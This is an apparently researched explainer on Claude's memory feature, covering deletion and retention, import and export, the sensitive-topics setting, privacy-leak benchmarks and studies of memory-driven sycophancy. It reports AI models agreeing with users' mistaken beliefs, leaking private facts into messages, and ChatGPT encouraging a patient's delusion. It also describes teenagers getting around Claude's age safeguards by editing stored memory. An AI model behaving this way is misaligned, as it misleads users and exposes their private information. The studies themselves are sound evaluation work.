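She deletes the chats before the project because Anthropic's *How can I create and manage projects?* does not say what happens to a project's chats when a user deletes the project. Step 5 is necessary because Claude keeps what it makes in a separate collection. According to Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them?*, designs, decks and documents all go into the Artifacts tab, where users can find them from any conversation. Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans* says that automatic deletion of a chat or project on those plans usually leaves its artifacts in place, and the planner should not assume that her plan works differently.

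She has to delete local Cowork history separately because it is on her computer. In an article for Team and Enterprise customers, Anthropic says that its standard retention rules do not cover this history. Anthropic also says that archiving a Cowork project only hides it and leaves the local data and files in place.

If the planner had deleted only the conversations, they would be gone from her chat history, but the project would still have its files, instructions and memory. Account memory might still contain the client's name, the budget and the contact person's preferences. A month later, she might ask for ideas for another client's event and get a suggestion based on the first client's budget.

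Some data can remain at Anthropic even after all eight steps. On the individual plans, a deleted conversation disappears from the user's history at once and from Anthropic's back-end systems within 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists the exceptions:

| Data | How long Anthropic may keep it |
|---|---|
| Chats from users who allow training, in de-identified form | Up to 5 years |
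| Inputs and outputs in chats that automated systems flag as breaking the usage policy | Up to 2 years |
| Safety scores for those chats | Up to 7 years |
| Data that comes with feedback, such as a thumbs-down | 5 years |

Anthropic does not use a deleted chat to train future models, but deletion does not affect models it has already trained or training runs in progress. Anthropic may also keep chats for legal reasons. The retention article does not give a retention period for deleted memory entries. In August, KIberblick looked for a statement on whether Anthropic trains on the entries themselves and found none.

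### The move from legacy memory

Anthropic recognised that some context might go missing when it replaced the single summary with separate entries. Users who thought Claude had forgotten something could export their legacy memory until 9 September 2026, paste the text back into Claude and highlight the missing part. They had to find the gaps themselves by comparing a continuous summary with a list of topics.

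Anthropic has not said how often the migration lost information, and independent reports of such losses are hard to find. The scarcity of reports is weak evidence of how often losses occurred, because a user might not have noticed a missing preference for months, and by then the export was no longer available.

A user who finds a fact missing from memory after the migration can check any data export made before it. Anthropic includes memory in its general data exports, so that export should contain the old summary. On a paid plan, the user can also ask Claude to search old chats for the fact and then remember it. The few Team and Enterprise users who still have legacy memory can copy their summary to a file before their organisation migrates.

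People can easily mistake forgetting caused by compaction for a migration problem. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) describes a thriller role-play of more than six thousand messages in a single chat. After Claude compacted the chat in late September, it no longer knew what had happened a few scenes earlier and guessed one event wrongly. EshAlora had to retell the main events. Because compaction caused the loss, exporting the legacy memory would not have restored the scenes.

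### Importing from another assistant

Free users got Claude's import tool on 2 March 2026, the same day they got memory. MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* (2026) described the tool as an attempt to win customers from ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. As of 1 December, the tool is available on every plan, on the web and in the desktop app.

The import tool works by copy and paste, without connecting to the other assistant. The user clicks "Start import" in the memory settings and copies the prompt that appears into the other assistant. The prompt is a request for every stored memory, including preferences, personal details, projects and past corrections, in the user's own words and with dates where possible. The user pastes the answer into Claude and clicks "Add to memory". Claude then saves what it considers important as separate entries.

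Information can get lost at two points. The first is the old assistant's answer. The import feature "is a prompt" (Willison, 2026), so it can't guarantee a complete answer. When DeepakNess (2026) ran it in Gemini, the answer included unexpected dated entries, such as one about owning a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. All Things How, a site with software guides, warns that ChatGPT sometimes returns only a handful of memories. The prompt includes a request to confirm that the list is complete, but the assistant's confirmation is no more reliable than its list.

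Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* calls imports experimental and says that Claude may not always take in what the user pastes. It adds that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work, although memory is no longer limited to work. Accounts by users and guide writers show that the results vary, but neither these accounts nor Anthropic give figures for how much Claude keeps.

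To check how much was imported, users can mark the ten most important lines in the old assistant's answer before importing, then look for each one under "Topics" afterwards. Checking the list is better than asking Claude the question Anthropic suggests, "What did you learn about me?", because Claude may leave things out of its reply. Users can add missing items by hand.

They should also remove anything Claude does not need before pasting, since the prompt specifically asks for family details.

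### Exporting, and the cost of switching

A user can export Claude's memory by copying the entries from the settings or asking Claude to write them out verbatim. Both methods produce plain text that the user can keep as a backup or paste into another assistant. Anthropic has a guided process for importing memory but not for exporting it.

Critics noted in August that stored context makes it harder to leave an assistant. TechCabal's *4 easy steps to move your ChatGPT memory to Claude* suggests that having to start from scratch may be the biggest obstacle to switching assistants. Anthropic uses the same argument to attract customers. Its *Switch to Claude without starting over* tells readers that they have "spent months teaching another AI how you work" and promises to import what matters in under a minute. After a few months with Claude, a user has the same reason to stay with Anthropic.

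Export does make leaving easier. Someone with thirty short entries about their job and writing style can move them in an afternoon, even if they have to retype some. Export helps less with past conversations, project files and connections to other services, which the list does not include. Leaving is therefore harder for a consultant with ten projects than for someone who mainly asks Claude quick questions.

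Penfield Labs' *Platform Risk is the AI Memory Problem Nobody Talks About* argues that people who keep their memory on a company's platform are exposed to that company's decisions. It cites OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026, when the model had 800,000 daily users by Penfield's count. The example also shows the limits of export, because a list of facts cannot reproduce how a particular model responded. None of these sources measures how many people stay with an assistant because of its memory.

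### How ChatGPT and Gemini compare

ChatGPT users can also open a list of their memories. A mid-2026 guide from the software company YouMind places it under Settings > Personalization > Manage Memories and suggests copying entries into Claude. This avoids the risk that ChatGPT leaves something out when it answers the import prompt.

Claude's import tool takes only pasted text. Gemini's can bring in past chats, which can preserve more of a user's history, but Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* says that Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models. Gemini saves the imported chats in the user's Activity, where the user can delete them.

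Willison praised Claude's first memory functions in 2025 because they showed users each search of their past chats and used no compressed profile. Claude has since added stored entries, so this praise now applies only to chat search. Someone choosing between assistants today will find a short test more useful than older comparisons. They can save an invented fact in one chat, delete that chat, and ask about the fact in a new one. In Claude, the fact should still be there.

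## Deciding whether to store sensitive topics

The setting "Include sensitive topics in memory" lets users decide whether Claude may save things such as details about their health. It is off by default. Users can also delete a saved entry later. Anthropic's rules for the setting were the same on 22 November 2026 as on 31 August.

### What Claude may store

Anthropic sorts information into three classes.

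| Class | Anthropic's examples |
|---|---|
| Stored by default | Role and projects, people and places in the user's work and life, communication preferences, coding style |
| Stored only if the user opts in | Health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity and "other similar areas" |
| Never stored | Government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history, immigration status, material that breaks Anthropic's usage policy |

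The bottom row combines the lists in Anthropic's August announcement and the help article. Material that breaks the usage policy appears only in the announcement, and account numbers appear only in the help article. Claude refuses to save anything in this class, even when the user asks, and tells the user so.

The boundaries of the opt-in class are vague. "Other similar areas" presumably includes sexual orientation, but Anthropic does not say whether it includes a divorce or debts. The best available evidence on money is *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), which had fictional users chat with five live AI products and then checked which of 83 kinds of personal fact each product had kept. Claude kept 31.3%, the smallest share of the five, but that included every financial fact, such as income, net worth and credit score. The test ran in June and July, before the new setting existed.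 Still, nothing in Anthropic's present lists clearly keeps a salary or a debt out of memory, so people who care about this may want to check their entries.

### How the setting works

Users can turn on storage of sensitive topics in the memory settings. Claude also offers this option once in chat, the first time it declines to save something because the topic is sensitive. Members of an organisation can use the option only if the owner allows it.

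Turning on sensitive topics doesn't make Claude save earlier remarks. Someone who mentioned coeliac disease in October and turned the setting on in November has to mention it again for Claude to save it. But on a paid plan, chat search can still find the October remark, so leaving the setting off doesn't guarantee that an old health problem will stay out of a new chat.

Each time Claude saves something sensitive, a notice appears above the message box, and the user can review the entry or change the setting. Older versions of the mobile app can't show this notice, and Claude doesn't save sensitive topics there, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*.

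If the user declines the notice or later turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive items it has saved. For a short break, pausing memory is better because it keeps the entries, so the user doesn't have to repeat everything afterwards. Anthropic does not explain how Claude identifies what to remove, and Claude could miss a detail such as an allergy mentioned in an entry about weekly meals. After turning the setting off, the user can check for anything left by reading through "Topics".

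Deletion worked fairly well for Claude in the summer test. Jarin and colleagues deleted all chats and memories, waited 48 hours and asked about the facts again. On average, 2.1% of Claude's answers still contained the deleted fact, compared with 17.8% for ChatGPT. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. The researchers did not test removal through the new setting.

### An allergy, and the trouble with notices

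Anthropic's example of a useful sensitive entry, the gluten allergy, is a good one because forgetting it could make someone ill, and few people would be embarrassed if it came up elsewhere.

Anthropic describes a single switch for all sensitive topics, so a user who turns it on to have Claude remember an allergy also allows it to save a depression diagnosis or a change of religion. The user can delete those entries one by one. A narrower solution is to leave the setting off and write the allergy into the instructions of a meal-planning project.

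The Next Web reported an objection from David Gewirtz of ZDNET that someone who wants help with a problem may not be reassured by a warning every time they discuss it. The notice appears only when Claude saves something, but a person who returns every week to talk about an eating disorder could still see it often. Saving silently would be worse, because the user would have to open the settings to discover a new entry about their health. The one-time offer may be harder to defend, because it appears when Claude first declines to save something sensitive, which could well be in the middle of a person's first conversation about a painful subject. Starting such a chat with memory off should avoid both the notice and the offer.

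Memory may also lead people to reveal more. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) describes experiments in which a model could infer more personal facts from what users said when the assistant had memory. Most of the users were simulated, but in a pilot with eight people, the model also inferred more new facts about every participant with memory on, even though the researchers had told them not to state any. Eight people are too few for a firm conclusion. If the effect is real, the notices won't cover all of it, because they appear only for what Claude recognises as sensitive and saves.

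### What a list of categories misses

A filter for sensitive topics can miss details that reveal them indirectly. "Has an appointment at the Park Street clinic every Tuesday" can look like a scheduling fact but suggests a health condition, and "sings at St Mary's on Sundays" can look like a hobby but suggests a religion. Both fit Anthropic's default class, which includes the places in a user's life. Anthropic has not said how Claude treats such cases. A filter strict enough to catch all of them would also discard much of what makes memory useful, such as when a person is free.

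The other difficulty is that whether a fact is appropriate to share depends on the setting. A patient's HIV status belongs in a message to their doctor but not in one to their landlord. The privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum built her 2004 theory of contextual integrity on this observation. Under this theory, privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting in which a person shared it, and those norms depend on people's roles and the purpose of the exchange. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) contrasts contextual integrity with a simple division into public and private facts.

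Anthropic's three classes are closer to that simple division, because they sort facts by subject rather than by who will receive them. Sorting by subject works reasonably well for deciding what to store, but Claude can't use it to decide whether a stored fact belongs in a particular email.

Memory makes the problem harder because people share a fact at one time and Claude uses it at another, which *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) calls a temporal version of the same problem. A user who mentions a disability while asking about train travel is thinking about that journey, not a job application Claude will help with later. People also disagree about the norms. The same paper cites a survey of 300 ChatGPT users by Tran and colleagues, in which safeguards such as anonymisation affected people's judgements more than the recipient's trustworthiness did.

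### How often assistants reveal stored facts

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models respect such norms. The researchers invented ten people with an average of 147 personal facts each and gave each person about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating with a landlord. GPT-5 marked which facts each task needed and which were improper to share, judging from the viewpoints of three kinds of people, who ranged from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned about it. The researchers counted only the facts on which all three agreed. A typical task needed about 7 facts, and about 84 were improper to share.

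The researchers put all of a person's memories in the prompt and had each model write every message five times. Claude Sonnet 4 revealed 44.4% of the protected facts at least once in a task where they did not belong. The figure was 25.1% for GPT-5, 14.8% for GPT-4o and 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B.

The 44% figure counts facts that Claude revealed at least once over many attempts, not messages that contained a leak. If a model reveals a fact with probability *p* in each message, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* independent messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 1% risk per message therefore grows to about 5% after five messages and 33% after forty. With GPT-5, the share of revealed facts rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after forty, and reached the full 25.1% only when the model wrote each message five times.

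Many errors involved the right subject but too much detail. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed, but also 14.3% of those it should not have received. Other messages included a divorce case number when writing to an HR department and mentioned a withheld bonus to an emergency room. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may encourage them to share whatever information they have. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) supports this with a result on the same benchmark, where further training for helpfulness made a model worse at distinguishing necessary facts from improper ones. A good result for one version of a model therefore may not hold for the next.

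When the researchers added facts to memory that were improper to share, and kept the number of necessary facts constant, GPT-5 revealed more of the improper facts and did no better at the tasks. This is the most relevant result for deciding about the setting, and it is a good reason not to store sensitive facts that Claude will rarely need.

The models in that benchmark are now old, and it counted only facts that a message stated in full. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and also checked whether their replies hinted at sensitive facts. Each fictional user had 27 ordinary memories and three that pointed to a health condition, a religion or money trouble. The models answered routine requests about hotels, travel, meals or meetings that did not require the sensitive fact. Another model then played the recipient and tried to guess that fact from the reply alone.

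| Model | Reply names the fact | Recipient infers it | Named, with privacy instruction | Inferred, with privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

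The percentages show how often at least one of five replies gave the fact away. For inference, they are based only on the recipient's first guess, minus the rate of correct guesses when memory contained no sensitive facts. The cues were often well-meant additions, such as a request for a low-salt meal or a hotel fridge for medication.

Whether the records named a condition made little difference. Huang and colleagues removed the conditions' names but kept details such as the medical supplies a person had bought. With the privacy instruction, recipients of GPT-6.1 Sol's replies inferred the condition in 20.6% of cases, compared with 21.0% when the names were left in. This is direct evidence for the concern about clinic appointments: a memory with no sensitive words can still lead Claude to write something revealing.

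The privacy instruction was to share only the personal details the recipient needed. With it, the share of Sonnet 5.5's replies that met all the user's stated requirements fell only slightly, from 90.9% to 90.2%. In *CIMemories*, stricter instructions had made GPT-5 leave out necessary facts as well. The tasks in *InferPriv* were simpler, and newer models may also follow such instructions better, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains.

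Limiting what a model recalls may protect sensitive facts better than instructions do. *HEAMS* (2026) compares memory systems on 729 tasks. With all memories in the prompt, replies revealed 50.8% of the facts they should have withheld, compared with 1.2% without memory. A system that recalled only what the task needed revealed 16.7%. It also had the highest share of replies that were both helpful and free of leaks, at 46.0%, compared with 29.1% when all memories were in the prompt. People outside Anthropic don't know how much of its memory Claude sees at once, so they can't tell which of these results is closer to Claude's.

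*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) shows that an attacker can sometimes detect whether a memory was in the prompt even if the reply never mentions it. The attacker must first study many of the model's outputs from prompts whose contents are known. A manager or landlord will not do that, so visible hints in a message matter far more for most users.

### Whether any test covers Claude's present memory

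As of early December 2026, no published test appears to measure how often Claude reveals facts from the memory that chat and Cowork now share. *CIMemories* and *InferPriv* used memories that the researchers wrote and placed in the prompt. Their results show how Claude models tend to handle personal facts in a prompt, but they don't cover what Claude chooses to save or any safeguards Anthropic has built into the product.

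*FORGETMENOT* tested the real product, but on free accounts, without Cowork, and before the August update. The July switch to separate entries also happened in the middle of the test period. The paper tested leaks to email recipients only in Gemini, because the other products did not send emails on their own in its tests. Gemini revealed the fact being tested in 31.9% of attempts, and the revealed facts included a miscarriage and a user's immigration status. The same test on Claude is overdue, because Cowork can now use Claude's memory.

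Jarin and colleagues found 26 kinds of fact in Claude's memory, but only 21 appeared in the list that users could see. The researchers found the other five only by asking. The test is worth repeating on the new design to check whether the list under "Topics" is complete.

### Example: a message to a manager

A project manager has turned on the sensitive topics setting. Claude has saved that she has multiple sclerosis, gets an infusion in hospital every fourth Thursday and is often tired in the afternoon. It has also saved her manager's name and his preference for short updates. She asks Cowork to draft this week's update. A product test has slipped from Wednesday to Friday because she was unwell, and her next infusion is on Thursday.

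| What Claude knows | What belongs in the message |
|---|---|
| The manager's name and preferred style | A greeting by name and a short text |
| The test has moved | The new date, Friday |
| She was unwell | Nothing, unless she wants to give the reason |
| She is away on Thursday | "I'm out on Thursday and Omar is covering", if her absence affects the work |
| Her diagnosis, the infusion and the hospital | Nothing |
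| She is tired in the afternoon | Nothing, though Claude can suggest a meeting at ten |

The last row shows that Claude can use a sensitive fact without revealing it, because a morning meeting needs no explanation. "Mornings are better for my energy levels", "treatment day" or a remark that she will be away every fourth Thursday would give the manager a hint. None of these names the condition, so a check for the words "multiple sclerosis" would miss them.

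The answer changes if she asks Cowork to request a permanent change to her working hours for health reasons. The manager then needs to know what she is asking for and perhaps that the reason is medical. She decides whether to name the diagnosis, so Claude should ask before including it. A letter to her neurologist, however, should clearly include the diagnosis.

She can reduce the risk by asking for a draft and telling Cowork to include only the personal details her manager needs, with no hints about her health. She should then read the draft as someone who doesn't know about her illness would. Turning memory off for the task would keep the saved diagnosis out, but Claude would also lose access to the manager's preferences. If her connected calendar has an entry for "infusion, 9 am", Cowork can still read it, whatever her memory settings.

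## Testing whether memory improves or distorts answers

An entry in Claude's memory about a user's job can make its advice more useful, but an entry about their opinions can lead Claude to agree with them when the evidence contradicts them. Researchers have measured both effects in other memory systems and in models with memories placed in the prompt. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured either effect in the memory that chat and Cowork share.

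### Evidence that memory helps

When Anthropic introduced memory in September 2025, it promised that "each conversation with Claude improves the next". Its August 2026 announcement promised less re-explaining. Neither text includes figures for time saved or the quality of the work.

Outside evidence suggests that Claude models are good at using a relevant memory once they have it. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 100 questions that they could answer well only by using facts about the user. Most questions required several facts, and some included similar but irrelevant ones. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to use all the relevant facts in 2% of cases, the best result of the 18, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11%. The median was 16.5%. The test supplied the memories, which other AI models had generated and people had checked, so it did not measure whether Claude saves the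 right facts.

Memory can also correct a model's mistakes. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) retested a model on questions it had got wrong on its own, giving it memories of a conversation in which the user held the right view. On moral questions, the model switched to the right answer about 87% of the time with two of the memory systems, compared with 72% when it saw the whole conversation. On science questions, the rate was about 40% either way. These percentages are rough because the model had got few questions wrong on its own.

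There is less evidence for Cowork, because Pulipaka and colleagues left out agents that use tools or plan in several steps. Memory may matter more in Cowork than in chat. A user who sees a wrong assumption in a chat answer can correct it in the next message, but an agent may work for an hour on the same assumption.

### What memory benchmarks ask

Most memory benchmarks test recall. A typical one, LoCoMo, has 1,986 questions about ten long dialogues, which average 588 turns and span up to 32 sessions each. Some of the questions are about time, and others are meant to mislead the model. In a multiple-choice version with ten options per question, Bensal and colleagues measured 73.6% accuracy for Mem0, a commercial memory system that developers can add to a model.

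*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined where such errors come from, using results on the LoCoMo, LongMemEval, STALE and PersonaMem benchmarks. In 47% to 66% of all cases, the system did not find the information it needed and answered wrongly. In only 6% to 14%, it found the information but still answered wrongly.

The pattern reverses on their own benchmark, which tests whether a model uses a memory sensibly. With three memory systems and the small model Qwen3-8B, 61% to 62% of errors came after the system had found the relevant memory. A good recall score is therefore weak evidence that memory improves answers. This matters especially for Claude if it sees all its entries at the start of a conversation, because it would then rarely fail to find an entry, and the main risk would be using one badly.

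Recall scores also tend to hide invented memories, because forgetting a fact and making one up count as the same error on a multiple-choice question. Users can check for invented memories by asking about something that never happened, such as "What did I decide about the Madrid office?" when there is no such office. Claude should answer that it has no record of it.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park et al., 2025) is the most realistic study of how memory affects it. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked a chatbot their ordinary questions, about 90 each on average. The researchers then condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile.

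Next, they asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in all ten. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o scored the answers and agreed with the majority of three human judges in 81.5% of a sample.

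| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For Claude Sonnet 4, a short profile made a large difference and the full conversations made almost none. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, had more influence than the facts in it. If so, the effect in Claude's own product depends heavily on instructions that Anthropic can change at any time. The result for GPT 5.1, the newest model in the test, shows that memory doesn't have to make a model more agreeable.

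The same study tested whether explanations of political topics shifted towards the user's views. They shifted only when the model could work out those views from the conversations, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This part used full conversations rather than profiles. Claude doesn't store political views by default, which should limit this effect in the shared memory.

To test factual and moral errors, Bensal and colleagues generated conversations in which a user expresses a plausible misconception, ran them through three commercial memory systems and then asked the model a related question. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 1.6% of the time when it saw the earlier conversation and 40.2% of the time when it saw what Mem0 had saved from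 it. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 5.7% to 41.2%. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

The likely cause is what the systems save. Mem0 kept an average of 1.3 short notes from each moral conversation, mostly recording what the user believed and leaving out the assistant's objections. When the simulated user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Someone who changes their mind in a conversation with Claude should therefore say so, because memory can't save a change they never mention.

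How far this applies to Claude depends on how Claude writes its memory entries, which Anthropic has not described in detail. Users can look under "Topics" for opinions that Claude has recorded as facts. The entry "Cold calling works best for our clients" is riskier than "believes that cold calling works best; Claude disagreed in October", because Claude is more likely to treat the first as fact.

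*PersistBench* reports the highest failure rates. It includes questions where memories are useful, 200 that call for an objective answer even though the memories contain a related belief, identity or claim to expertise, and 200 that test whether answers include irrelevant details from memory. The table gives failure rates, so lower is better.

| Model | Sycophancy | Irrelevant details | Useful facts missed |
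|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 59.0% | 4.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 40.0% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.5% | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 59.5% | 4.0% |
| Median of 18 models | 97.8% | 53% | 16.5% |

These figures overstate how often an ordinary user would meet the problem. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure that kept the combinations of memories and questions most likely to make models fail. For sycophancy and irrelevant details, they also counted a question as failed if any of three answers failed, so a rate of 87.5% could mean a failure rate as low as 50% per answer. They consider the sycophancy questions close to real use, but the percentages are hard to accept as realistic when the questions were selected this way. The comparison between models is more reliable, and six human judges ranked a sample of eight models in much the same order.

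All three experiments used older models than Claude users have now. They all show that memory can increase sycophancy, and two suggest that a condensed memory is often worse than the conversation it came from. The size of the effect varies so much with the model and the instructions that none of these percentages is a good estimate for Claude today.

### Irrelevant personal details

A model can also use a true, harmless memory that is irrelevant to the question. When Claude got memory on individual plans, Axios warned that memory could make chatbots seem overfamiliar to people who mix work and private chats. The problem is more serious when the irrelevant detail changes the substance of an answer.

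In *PersistBench*, models failed most often, in about 61% of cases, when memories about education and formative experiences were paired with questions about health. Models also often applied the user's characteristics to someone else, for example by assuming that a friend shares the user's diet. When the researchers replaced each question's memories with those from another question chosen at random, failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of the original rate. Models are therefore more likely to go wrong when a memory shares a theme or a phrase with the question.

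Some memory systems cause little harm of this kind. Xiang and colleagues tested whether a model respects the limits of a preference, such as a user's liking for short texts when a team report needs full detail. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 79% right with the full conversation history, and between 74% and 83% with four of the seven memory systems. With Mem0 it got only 28% right, but the share of answers that wrongly followed the user's preference rose only from 17% to 21%, so most of the extra errors must have had another cause, perhaps missing information.

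### Outdated facts

Jobs, prices and preferences change, and a memory system has to identify which information is current. Xiang and colleagues tested this with preferences that users had later changed or reversed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash relied on the outdated preference in 16% of cases when given the full conversation history, and in 22% to 49% of cases when used with memory systems.

Finding the new preference was often not enough to produce a right answer. With Mem0 and Qwen3-8B, answers were right 53% of the time when the system supplied only the new preference, but 26% when it also supplied the old one. Another system, A-Mem, supplied both in almost every case and got 24% right. Qwen3-8B is a small model, and a current Claude model would probably do better, but the result is still a good reason to correct an old entry rather than add a second one beside it.

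### What reduces these errors

Asking a model to be careful with its memories helps on some tasks and hurts on others. With such an instruction and the full conversation history, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 31.6 points higher when memory conflicted with evidence. It scored 13 to 21 points lower, depending on the memory system, on tasks where the user's preferences should have shaped the answer.

In *MemSyco-Bench*, asking "Are you sure?" after an answer lowered average scores by 10 to 28 points, because the models tended to repeat or strengthen an answer that memory had already influenced. If a user suspects that memory has affected an answer, it is better to ask the question again in a new chat with memory off.

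Stricter filtering has a similar drawback. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave models only the memories whose wording closely matched the question, irrelevant details disappeared and sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%. But the models then failed on 97% of the questions that required memory, up from 20%.

The best result came from changing what the system stores. Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's short notes with summaries of what both the user and the assistant said. Sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and recall improved slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. They caution that their summaries had no way to replace old information, so the method might get worse as conversations accumulate.

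Claude users can't change how memory works, but they can choose when to use it. Memory is most useful for work that has to fit a particular person or company. It helps less, and could do more harm, when someone wants a second opinion on their own plan or an answer to a factual question. In those cases, turning memory off for that chat is an easy precaution.

### Delusional and dependent conversations

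Some people have come to believe false and dangerous things during long conversations with chatbots. Jain and colleagues describe a ChatGPT user who became convinced that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. ChatGPT told another person, a psychiatric patient, that he could jump off a 19-storey building and fly if he believed hard enough. Memory could carry such a belief into every new chat, where the model might otherwise have started afresh and disagreed.

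In August 2025, The New York Times linked the introduction of memory across chats in ChatGPT to an increase in reports of delusional conversations, according to TechYes. This is weak evidence that memory caused the increase, because the number of ChatGPT users was growing quickly at the time and press coverage encourages more people to report such cases. The man with the formula had spent 300 hours in conversation with ChatGPT, long enough for the conversation to reinforce his belief without any stored entries.

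The sycophancy experiments make the concern plausible, because a model disagrees with a user's mistaken belief less often when the belief appears in a stored note. But they tested ordinary misconceptions and everyday conflicts, and included no participants in a mental health crisis. Nobody has shown how often memory makes conversations with people in crisis worse.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), the best outside test of Claude, points to a different problem. Testers used accounts for fictional teenagers in January and February 2026, with memory both on and off. Claude was firm about emotional attachment. When a tester called it a close friend, Claude explained why it could not be one and asked about people in the tester's life. It also responded well to signs of a crisis within a conversation.

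That protection often disappeared when the tester opened a new chat. After a tester showed signs of suicidal thoughts, Claude refused to give information about harmful substances, but it answered the same question in detail in a new chat, even with memory on. Here the danger came from Claude forgetting a reason to be careful. The organisation also pointed out that teenagers could delete or change what Claude had stored about their age and then get less restricted answers.

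The test gives examples rather than rates, and it used the earlier memory design. The present default may leave the same gap, because Claude doesn't store health information unless the user opts in. If a user mentions suicidal thoughts in one chat, Claude may not know about those thoughts in the next. Turning on sensitive topics might close the gap, but Claude would then also store painful information that could come up at the wrong moment. No published test compares the two risks.

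### Anthropic's own safety tests

Anthropic acknowledged at the start that memory "introduces new safety considerations". When it extended memory to Pro and Max in October 2025, it said it had tested the feature extensively. BGR's *Claude Memory Is Now Available To Pro And Max Subscribers* quotes Anthropic's statement that the tests covered "sensitive wellbeing-related topics and edge cases", including whether memory could reinforce harmful patterns, make Claude too accommodating or help users get around its safeguards.

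These are the right questions, and the tests found problems. Anthropic said it found areas where Claude's responses "needed refinement" and made "targeted adjustments" to memory, according to Engadget's *Claude can now compartmentalize as part of a major memory upgrade*. It did not say what the problems were, how often they occurred or how much the adjustments helped. The tests covered legacy memory, not the individual entries that chat and Cowork now share.

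Anthropic's August 2026 announcement does not mention safety tests of the shared memory, and Anthropic's help article gave no test results as of 22 November.

Results could also appear in system cards, the long reports that Anthropic publishes with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, a week after the memory update. Its contents list has sections on suicide and self-harm, disordered eating and honesty, but none on memory. Anthropic has also had newer models continue real chats that went wrong with older ones, to test whether Claude can change course. It uses this test to study conversations about suicide and self-harm. The test covers conversations already under way, whereas memory adds a few sentences to a new one.

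Anthropic may well have good results that it hasn't published. Until it publishes them, users can't tell whether the shared memory makes Claude more sycophantic. The most direct way to find out is to test it on their own account.

### A test with 20 questions

The test compares Claude's answers to the same 20 questions with memory on and off. It requires 40 short chats and a second person to judge the answers.

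1. Choose 20 questions on which Claude's memory contains your view and which have an answer that doesn't depend on who is asking. If an entry says that you prefer email marketing, you could ask which kind of advertising works best for small shops. Write down your view on each question in advance.
2. Turn off "Search and reference chats" in the settings. A chat with memory off doesn't search past chats, so if search stayed on, only the other half of the test could use it.
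3. Remove any of these views from your profile preferences, which could influence both halves.
4. Copy the entries under "Topics" into a document, so that you can recognise new ones later.
5. Ask each question in two new chats outside projects, one with memory on and one with memory off. Use the same wording, model and settings. Toss a coin to decide which comes first.
6. After each chat with memory on, check "Topics" and delete any entry that the question created. Otherwise, it could affect the next answer.
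7. Paste each pair of answers into a document, using another coin toss to decide which is A and which is B. Remove phrases such as "as you mentioned before", but keep a count of them, because they show how often Claude brought up its memory.
8. Give the judge the answers and your list of views. For each pair, the judge decides whether A or B leans more towards your view, or whether there is no difference.
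9. Finally, check "Topics" once more, delete the test chats and turn chat search back on.

The judge should also say which answer is more accurate, or more useful where accuracy is hard to judge. Without this second question, you can't tell sycophancy from a correct answer that happens to match the user's view. It also helps to have the judge guess which answers used memory. If most guesses are right, the answers contained clues, and the judge may not have been impartial.

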